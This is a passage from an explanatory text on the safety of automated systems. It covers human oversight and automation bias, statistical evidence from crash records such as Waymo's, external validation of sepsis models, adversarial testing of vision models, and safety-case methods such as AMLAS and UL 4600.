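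Another reply is that an imperfect overseer is better than none. In the invented screening programme, the radiologist cuts the missed cancers from 200 to 160 even with automation bias. That is a good reason to keep the radiologist if the hospital would use the model anyway. But if the hospital adopts the model *because* a radiologist will check it, the right comparison is with the 150 cancers that radiologists miss on their own, and the change does harm because ten more are missed. Green's objection is strongest here.

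Green would still allow human oversight, but agencies would have to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. Requiring such evidence would suit hospitals and vehicle operators just as well.

### Elish and the moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can take the blame for a failure, often despite having had only limited control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

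One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

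The same thing can happen wherever an organisation adds a person to check a model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous advice about drugs. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies the idea to military teams, whose members may understand what is happening but feel unable to change it. They may also suffer lasting distress when others hold them responsible for civilian deaths.

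Operators do sometimes fail at a job they could have done. The prosecutor in the Tempe case said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish's description suggests. Yet Uber gave her alone a task that people are known to do badly, and rarely checked how she did it. Holding her responsible does not require excusing the company. Civil courts can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, as a jury did in a verdict against Tesla, but in the Tempe prosecution only the driver faced charges.

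*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether a role demands too much of the person or creates conflicting duties. A nurse with one minute per patient and no access to patient records can't reasonably be held responsible for a chatbot's errors. Overseers may not see where responsibility lies. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), software limited participants to six, four, two or one possible intervention. Participants held the software's developer no more responsible when they had one option than when they had six. A deployer can make the division of responsibility clearer by stating in advance which errors it expects the overseer to catch and taking responsibility for the rest.

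### Testing whether an overseer can catch errors

The most direct way to test overseers is to plant errors in the outputs they review and count how many they catch. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* did this with trainees reading breast images, and recorded automation bias when a trainee's answer matched the AI's planted mistake. A deployer should also have similar staff read the same cases without the model, since some errors are hard for anyone to spot. It should also count how often overseers reject correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

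The number of planted errors limits how precisely the test can measure an overseer's catch rate. If an overseer catches 20 out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be from 35 to 65 percent. With 100 out of 200, the range narrows to 43 to 57 percent.

Planted errors must also be rare, because people become more alert when they see many mistakes. If one case in every 200 contains a planted error, it takes 8,000 cases to include 40 of them. Ten radiologists who each read 50 scans a day would need 16 working days. The 40 errors would give a useful figure for the department, but each radiologist would see only about four, too few to identify someone who is struggling. The hospital also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors before they affect a patient.

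Developers can't safely test drivers by putting a real pedestrian in front of a car, so they have to use simulators and test tracks, and then measure drivers' attention on the road with cameras. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose measuring how quickly people detect a failure and how long a stop command takes to work. If the overseers do badly, more training may not be enough. The deployer can change the role, for example by requiring an independent opinion first or adding a second operator. Otherwise, it should estimate the risk without relying on the overseer.

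### When many vehicles call at once

A remote assistant usually advises a driverless vehicle without steering it, for example by confirming that it may pass a parked lorry. The assistant can't prevent a collision that is two seconds away, because the vehicle must request help and the assistant must make sense of the scene before responding. Remote assistance therefore suits vehicles that have already slowed or stopped, and how long they wait depends on staffing.

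Suppose a fleet has 300 vehicles, each of which calls once every four hours, and a call takes three minutes on average. The average number of assistants in use is:

75 calls an hour × 1/20 of an hour per call = 3.75

Four assistants could barely keep up with the calls. If the calls arrive independently and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 66 seconds with five assistants and 2 seconds with eight, so eight seems comfortably enough.

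The formula fails when one event makes many vehicles call at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. If 100 vehicles call at the same moment and each call takes three minutes, the average wait for one of the eight assistants is 17 minutes, and the last vehicles wait 36. Answering every call immediately would take 100 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

It is more practical to limit how many vehicles can need help at once and how dangerous it is for them to wait. Vehicles should pull out of traffic before calling if they can do so safely, and assistants should answer a car on a railway crossing before one at the kerb. The operator can also limit how many vehicles a single event could stop. With eight assistants and three-minute calls, at most 24 vehicles can call at once without any of them waiting more than six minutes.

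## Measuring the risk that remains

Once a deployer has limited the model's role, built a fallback and tested the overseers, it needs to estimate how often the whole system will still hurt someone. The simplest evidence is a record of use in which nobody was hurt. Such a record supports a precise claim, but that claim is often much weaker than people expect.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that harmful events occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then:

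P(no events) = e^(−λn)

If the rate were high, a long clean record would be unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for λ:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

After n miles without an event, the 95 percent upper limit on the event rate is 3/n per mile. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one event would have been more than 95 percent. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one event in n miles, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three.

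Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to automated cars in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need this many miles without a death:

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* uses the same rule with rounder numbers, and estimates that showing a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death.

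Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is probably below that of human drivers. To estimate a rate to within 20 percent, a company has to observe about 96 events, because the random variation in a count is roughly its square root. At the human death rate, observing 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

### Failure rates that nobody can test

Failure rate targets in aviation are much lower, usually one per billion flight hours for a failure that would destroy an airliner. To show that a system meets this target by the 3/n rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. This would take about 340 years with a thousand test rigs running around the clock.

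Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Redundancy, the most tempting of these, does not solve it. If two programs each fail about once in 30,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers could verify each program's failure rate with about 90,000 hours of testing. But they would also have to show that the failures are independent, and programs written by separate teams are known to fail on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often the two fail together would require detecting an event expected once in a billion hours, which is the original problem.

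Test results are rarely the only evidence, however. Engineers also know how they designed the system and what their analysis found. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed, combines that knowledge with a clean record without requiring more detailed beliefs than the assessor really holds. The assessor states one thing, such as being 90 percent confident that the rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of belief that fits this statement. If θ is the initial confidence and p is the rate the assessor wants to rule out, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, after n clean miles, is at least:

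θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Take p as the human death rate in RAND's calculation and ε as a tenth of it. To reach 95 percent confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, an assessor needs:

| Initial confidence that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Good engineering evidence can therefore replace many test miles, but an assessor with little of it needs more miles than RAND's figure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for automated vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), and accepted that some targets will stay out of reach. The aircraft target is one of these, because an assessor who starts out 90 percent confident gains less than a thousandth of a percentage point from 100,000 failure-free hours. Nearly all the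 confidence has to come from the engineering, which is a problem for neural networks because engineers can't trace their behaviour back to a specification.

### Expanding in stages

A deployer that can't prove a very low rate can still limit how much harm it risks while it gathers evidence. Suppose a delivery fleet has driven 10 million miles without injuring anyone. The upper limit on its injury rate is 3 / 10 million, or 0.3 per million miles. If a regulator allows 1 million more miles, the expected number of injuries at that limit is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is about 26 percent. If no one is injured in those miles either, the limit falls to 0.27 per million and the regulator can allow slightly more miles.

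The risk at each stage depends heavily on how fast the fleet expands. A fleet that adds 10 percent to its total mileage at each stage never risks more than 0.3 expected injuries per stage, while one that doubles its total risks up to 3, however long its clean record. The rule gives no bound when n is zero, so evidence for the first miles has to come from other sources, such as simulation or tests with a safety driver. Waymo's safety board can attach a mileage cap to an approval, which makes such staging possible.

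All of this assumes that the next million miles will involve the same software and similar roads, weather and traffic. If only 1 percent of the 10 million miles were in heavy rain, the fleet has driven just 100,000 miles in such rain, and the limit for those conditions is 30 injuries per million miles. A company that relied on the overall figure when moving this fleet to a rainy city could underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

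The operator must also notice every event and decide in advance when the count starts, because a count that restarts after each crash will always be zero.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driverless operation. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with what human drivers would have had over the same distance:

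| Most severe result of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts and assume that the human rates are exact. The bottom row has the widest interval because it is based on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo had 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 percent fewer involving cyclists. The smallest reduction was 48 percent, for rear-end crashes, which now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

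Waymo calculates the human figures from police records in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82.

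Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or the vehicles involved. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so in 2022 the country had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a driverless fleet look much worse than it is.

### An independent check

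Waymo's staff produced these comparisons, so an outside study is especially useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried one out, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. They handled unreported crashes differently. Because companies have had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

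Of 1,692 incident records from 2021 to 2024, 977 remained after duplicates were removed, and 736 after the removal of incidents that did not qualify, such as those on private property. Only 159 of these were judged serious enough that someone might have called the police. Waymo's cars were driving without a human in 64 of those, over about 50 million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
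|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo car hit from behind | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Pedestrian involved | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The results for all crashes and for injuries are convincing. The other results rest on only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, so they are compatible with a large improvement or with none. Waymo's later figures for pedestrians and cyclists are more informative because they cover more than five times the mileage, but nobody outside the company has reproduced them yet.

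Both comparisons find about 80 percent fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars, even though they start from very different human rates, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's and 1.49 in IIHS's. IIHS did not add unreported crashes to the human total or give extra weight to busy districts, but it also applied a stricter test to Waymo's crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes of all severities. Its human figure there covers the whole urban area, including quieter places than the streets where Waymo's cars mostly drove, which may explain part of the difference.

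*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, without using mileage, for every company that reports to the federal government. If a company's cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at junctions, junction crashes should make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The results point the same way as Waymo's, but this method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

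### What the record leaves open

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, as Koopman has often objected. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 percent fewer than recent models, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap. Sobriety and attention could explain more, although careful drivers would need to have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo. Teoh and colleagues add that a vehicle is not safe merely because it has a lower crash rate than people.

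Driverless cars also often travel empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with a deployed airbag fell by 82 percent, as injury crashes did.

Other objections concern how far the results extend. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu of the University of Michigan notes that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants companies to disclose how much remote staff contribute. Both are right that the record covers a particular service, including its remote staff, on particular roads. It is not evidence about freeways or other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless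 cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticises the federal government for not requiring companies to publish it.

Koopman raises the more fundamental objection that companies keep changing their software, and a bad update could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. He told Zipper that companies should restart counting miles after each major update. This is quite practical for measuring injuries. Over 20 million miles, human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate and Waymo's cars about 13, so a serious deterioration would show up quickly. But companies would never accumulate enough miles between major updates to draw conclusions about deaths.

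Liu would also like outsiders to run controlled tests. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Tests like this can expose a poor system quickly, since one that bad has only a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 miles without a crash. Confirming that a system is good takes far longer, and the result depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

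### Deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but that calculation requires that no one was killed. According to Zipper, by January 2026 Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is a higher death rate than the US average of about one death per 80 million miles.

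The arithmetic is correct, but two events are too few to support the comparison. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The comparison also mixes units, as described above, because the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's areas were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about three fatal crashes in 127 million miles, so two is unremarkable.

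The later figures are slightly more encouraging. Waymo lists about three crashes with a serious injury or a death through June 2026, so at most three of the crashes it could classify were fatal. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time, so Waymo's fleet could still be that dangerous. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

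With so few deaths, a single case can change the result, and so can the rule for counting it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane. A count of every fatal crash involving a Waymo car would include this one, but a count of those its software caused might not. Whichever rule an analyst chooses must also apply to human drivers.

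### When a model moves to a new hospital

In medicine, the assumption that conditions stay the same often fails when a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere. Researchers check for this through external validation, testing the model on patients from a site not involved in developing it.

A well-known failure was Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model to warn staff about patients at risk, and Epic also supplied their records software. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Their main measure was the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis as higher risk than a random patient without it, so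 guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At the alert level studied, the model missed 67 percent of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It still raised an alert for 18 percent of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. A hospital that relied on the supplier's figures would have greatly overestimated how well the model protected its patients.

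Some models transfer much better. *Evaluating Sepsis Watch Generalizability Through Multisite External Validation of a Sepsis Machine Learning Model* (Valan et al., 2025) tested a model from Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina on about 205,000 emergency visits at four sites of a community health system in Ohio. The model, Sepsis Watch, scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on the same measure. The two studies covered different kinds of patients and may have defined sepsis differently, so they don't show exactly how much better Sepsis Watch is, but they do show that a hospital can't predict from the supplier's results alone whether a model will work there. Even in Ohio, a large share of the alerts would have been false at most settings, because sepsis is rare among emergency patients.

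A hospital can measure a sepsis model's detection rate with a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. If 7 percent of patients develop sepsis, as in Michigan, the hospital needs about 1,430 admissions to observe 100 cases. A large hospital admits that many patients within weeks. If the model catches 80 of the 100 cases, its true detection rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent. The trial should include only scores the model gave before treatment began. Otherwise, the model may appear to predict sepsis when it is only detecting that a doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

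### Why a clean record says little about attacks

All the methods above treat the inputs as something like a random sample of what the system will meet, but an attacker chooses them. A car's software might misread only one sign in 10 million under normal conditions, yet an attacker who finds an alteration that causes a misreading can apply it to a sign that a thousand cars pass every day.

The frequency of attacks isn't stable either. Waymo's record contains some information about it, since any attacks during those 271.3 million miles caused few known injuries. But attackers respond to opportunities, and a newly published method, a dispute with the company or a war can raise the number of attempts from none to many in a week. The 3/n rule can't account for this because it assumes a constant rate.

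A deployer can still estimate parts of the risk, such as how many people could reach the camera's field of view, how much an attack would cost and how quickly staff would notice one. But these estimates come from judgement and from testing the safeguards, so the deployer should not present them as measured failure rates.

### What attack tests can show

In an attack test, specialists try to make the system fail. If they succeed, the test proves that a weakness exists and gives some idea of the skill, time and access needed to exploit it, but if they don't, it shows only that those people did not succeed with those methods. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. Attack tests are also good for comparisons, such as checking whether an update has made a model easier to fool.

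The software that runs the attack can itself be faulty. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same computing budget and scoring it by how close it came to the best result that any of them achieved. One strong attack scored 90.9 percent in one software library's version and 26 percent in another's. Details such as the number of restarts can cause such differences. A company that used the weaker version would conclude that its model was much more robust than it is.

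Testers can check whether an attack is broken by removing the limit on how much it may change an image. The attack should then succeed every time, since it could replace a picture of a stop sign with one of a tree. If it doesn't, the test is faulty. Testers should also use more than one implementation of an attack and adapt their attacks to the model's defences.

Averages can hide the weakest cases. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1 percent of a model's training images, choosing images that a small change was likely to affect. After training, they attacked the images the model had learned to label wrongly, trying to restore the correct answer. They succeeded with 91.1 percent of these, compared with 36.8 percent for a conventional attack on ordinary images. Because the researchers had created the weak points themselves,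 the two rates do not measure quite the same thing, and the first does not estimate what an attacker could achieve on a real system. But an attacker needs only one fragile region, and the experiment shows that a model can have such regions with little effect on its average.

### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Attack tests can also make a system look weaker than it is, particularly when researchers test a model on its own rather than the product that contains it. Most published attacks on traffic-sign recognition had been tested on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried existing attacks on the systems in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions in particular cars, but most did not carry over, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research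 had suggested.

The researchers traced much of this to a feature that many commercial systems share. Once the car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past the location. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore keep the car from recognising it during the whole approach. If the camera takes 20 usable images and the attack works on each with a probability of 95 percent, the chance that it works on all of them is:

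0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Successive images are similar, so the real figure would be higher, but it could still be well below 95 percent. The same memory makes a false sign more likely to work, because one mistaken recognition may be enough. A test that scored single images would overstate the danger of hidden signs and understate the danger of false ones.

These results are a reason to test complete vehicles, but the low overall success rate should not reassure carmakers much. The attacks came from earlier academic work that did not target these cars. Someone who bought one of the cars and spent months adapting an attack to it might do considerably better.

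## Arguing that the system is safe enough: the safety case

By this stage a deployer has separate findings, such as crash counts, brake tests, attack tests and a written operating domain. Someone still has to show from these together that the system is safe enough to use, usually by writing a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

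### Claims, argument, evidence and assumptions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the shuttle stops for anyone in its path". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as the results of brake tests. The argument explains why those tests are enough to support that claim. A case also lists its assumptions, which the argument depends on but the case does not prove, such as that mechanics replace the brake pads on time.

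Large claims usually rest on smaller ones. Engineers often draw these claims as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, so a reviewer can follow any claim down and see whether it ends in evidence.

The practice of writing safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It later spread to offshore oil, military aircraft, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The developer's safety engineers usually write the case, people outside the project review it, and the risk owner relies on it when deciding whether to sign for the residual risk. In some industries, a regulator also requires a safety case.

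Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that developers draft the safety case once the requirements exist and revise it as the design matures. In their experience, many carmakers leave the writing until the end of development. Drafting early helps the team see what evidence it will need, while teams that start late tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they already have.

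Work on the safety case continues after launch, because a retrained model, a new route or an accident can undermine its argument. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a model without telling the operator, whose safety case would then describe the old version.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces one piece of the argument.

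*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows all six for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not.

| Stage | What the developer must show | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet | Required braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, on an empty rural road in clear daylight |
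| 2. Requirements | That measurable targets for the model capture those requirements | Allowed the model to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and to raise at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Simulated 4,928 scenarios with a pedestrian and 100 with a shape such as a cone |
| 4. Learning | That the type of model and the training suit the task, and that the model passes the developers' own tests | Trained a standard object detector and tested it on 139,526 images |
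| 5. Verification | That the model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen | Had engineers from another company test it on new figures, including a child |
| 6. Deployment | That the whole system stays safe with the model installed, even when the model is wrong | Ran 38 driving scenarios, then repeated them with small random changes |

A safety case can most easily go wrong unnoticed at Stage 2, because a model can meet its targets and still be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 70 is much worse than reading it as 30, but an accuracy figure counts each as one error.

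Stage 3 quickly becomes very large. In another of their examples, a model has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at 7 times of day, in 7 types of weather and with 8 degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and the developer should know which ones are missing from the data.

The SMIRK model easily met its target for missed pedestrians in the developers' own tests, with a rate of about 0.3 percent. However, it raised about four false detections per 1,000 images, four times the limit. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images cut false detections to about one in 8,000 images, but it also rejected 20 images in which the model had correctly found a pedestrian. Once the monitor rejects an object, the system ignores it from then on. This works against cones, but the car might not brake for a real person in unusual clothing.

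Borg and colleagues' safety case does not cover deliberate attempts to fool the detector, even though it ran to 34 documents and other items of evidence for a simulated car on an empty road. They were following ISO 21448, a standard that addresses hazards arising when a car works as designed but its abilities fall short, and that excludes attacks.

AMLAS addresses attacks in stage 6, where the developer has to predict the bad inputs the model may receive, including adversarial ones, and show that the system detects the resulting errors and responds acceptably. A developer who cannot show that a model resists attack can therefore still try to show that the system handles the model's failures acceptably.

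### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the system's safety requirements as given. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the whole product, including its maintenance and its interaction with people. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case and gives a long list of topics it must address, but it sets no minimum level of driving performance. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and sound.

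UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. For example, if a safety case claims that a vehicle detects road works, the operator could count how often the vehicle enters a closed lane. If the count exceeded a set threshold, the claim would need to be reviewed.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, extends ISO 21448 and the functional safety standard ISO 26262 to errors that come from training data or the limits of a model. It also gives guidance on structuring the safety argument, which Loba and colleagues describe as an activity that spans the system's whole life. It is mainly useful to carmakers for connecting evidence about a model to processes their engineers already follow. Neither document offers a way to make a detector withstand attack, so the developer still has to find a safety claim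 that is true even though the detector remains vulnerable.

### A pedestrian detector that anyone can fool

Suppose that a company wants to run a small driverless shuttle on a hospital campus. A camera-based model detects pedestrians, and the team knows that a printed pattern on a coat can hide a person from it. The claim that everyone would like to make is that the detector is robust. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the general form of such a claim:

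for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A(i) means that the input meets the stated assumptions, M(i) is the model's output, and G is the guarantee, in this case that the model detects any pedestrian present. One coat is enough to make the statement false. Burton explains that developers cannot prove such a statement for every input anyway, so they normally claim that the guarantee holds with high enough probability:

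P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ the acceptance criterion

That version does not help here either, because an attacker chooses which inputs occur.

Some developers leave attacks out of the safety case. *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, a 2024 paper on assuring autonomous systems, allows a team to claim that resistance to attack is irrelevant to how its system will be used, if experts in safety, AI and the field concerned approve the reasoning. This might be fair for a camera inside a sealed machine, but it is harder to justify on a hospital campus, which anyone can enter. The omission would be worse still in defence. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that an argument based on tests in the best conditions will not hold once there is an adversary.

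The better option is to assume that attacks on the camera will succeed. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) takes this approach to language models, and judges a case by how well the system deals with successful attacks. The shuttle company could claim the following:

*If the camera model misses a person who is in the shuttle's path and at least 10 metres ahead, the shuttle still stops before reaching them.*

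To make this true, the company fits a laser scanner that watches the 12 metres in front of the shuttle. Simple, conventional software applies the brakes if anything larger than a football is in the way, without trying to identify it. The shuttle travels at 4 metres per second, about 9 mph. It takes half a second to react and slows by 2 metres per second every second on dry ground, or by 1 on wet ground, so its stopping distances are:

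dry: 4 × 0.5 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 6 metres

wet: 4 × 0.5 + 4² / (2 × 1) = 10 metres

The claim then breaks down into four smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone in the path | 3,000 test runs without a miss, using dummies, some of them in patterns that fool the camera model | The dummies reflect laser light as people do |
| The shuttle stops within 10 metres | Brake tests on dry and wet ground | The speed limiter works and mechanics maintain the brakes |
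| Whatever defeats the camera model leaves the scanner working | Separate power, wiring and computers, and an analysis of common-cause failures | The shuttle does not run in thick fog, and attackers target only the camera |
| The driving software cannot cancel the stop | Code review and tests with deliberately introduced faults | Nobody changes the braking unit without a new review |

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean runs give an upper limit of one miss in 1,000. If the fleet met ten people a year whom someone had hidden from the camera, the expected number of collisions would be at most 10 × 1/1,000 a year, or one in 100 years. The figure of ten is a guess. With 100 such encounters a year, the limit would be one collision in ten years. The safety case should give both results so that the risk owner can see how much the estimate depends on the guess.

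SMIRK's design could not support this claim, because the car brakes for an object only if its camera model classifies it as a pedestrian. An attack that hides a person from the model therefore prevents braking. The shuttle can brake without identifying the object its scanner detects, so it will also stop for cardboard boxes. This is tolerable at 9 mph but could cause rear-end crashes on a fast road. A car on such a road would need a different safety argument, which may not exist.

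### The gap that someone has to accept

The claim does not cover two dangers. The first is that a person steps out less than 10 metres ahead of the shuttle. A working camera model would detect them at the kerb and slow the shuttle in advance, but the scanner reacts only once they are in the way. If they step out 4 metres ahead on wet ground, the shuttle hits them at about 3.5 metres per second, barely slower than it was going. The company can reduce this danger by limiting the shuttle to 2 metres per second wherever people stand close to the route, so that it can stop within 3 metres even in the wet.

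The other danger is an attacker who defeats both the camera and the scanner. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that layered defences limit an attack only when the signals they rely on are observable and trustworthy. The company has no sound way to estimate how often anyone would try this. The safety case should therefore state the gap plainly, in words such as these:

*The camera model can be made to miss a person, and no known measure prevents this. Someone who hides a person from both the camera and the scanner can cause a collision at full speed. We have no reliable estimate of how often this will happen.*

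The risk owner then accepts or refuses that risk for a particular software version, route and period. The statement is useful partly because it is uncomfortable to sign. A safety case that included only the detector's passed robustness tests would hide the same danger.

### Defeaters

In safety engineering, a defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of a safety case. It may count directly against a claim, as the patterned coat does, or it may concern the quality of the evidence or the reasoning. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes how a developer can organise such doubts in a separate argument about confidence, which covers whether the stated context is valid, whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether the conclusion follows from it.

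A team can respond to a defeater by gathering more evidence, changing the system or changing the claim. If a reviewer of the shuttle's case noticed that the brake tests used an empty vehicle, the team could repeat them with a full load. If the camera and the scanner turned out to share a fuse, the team would have to change the wiring. The patterned coat calls for a change to the claim, because it disproves "the detector is robust" but doesn't affect a claim that already assumes the detector has failed. Narrowing a claim is honest as long as the team states in the case what the new version leaves out. But a team could keep narrowing a claim until it was true but useless, so the reviewer should check that it still covers the situations in which people are likely to get hurt.

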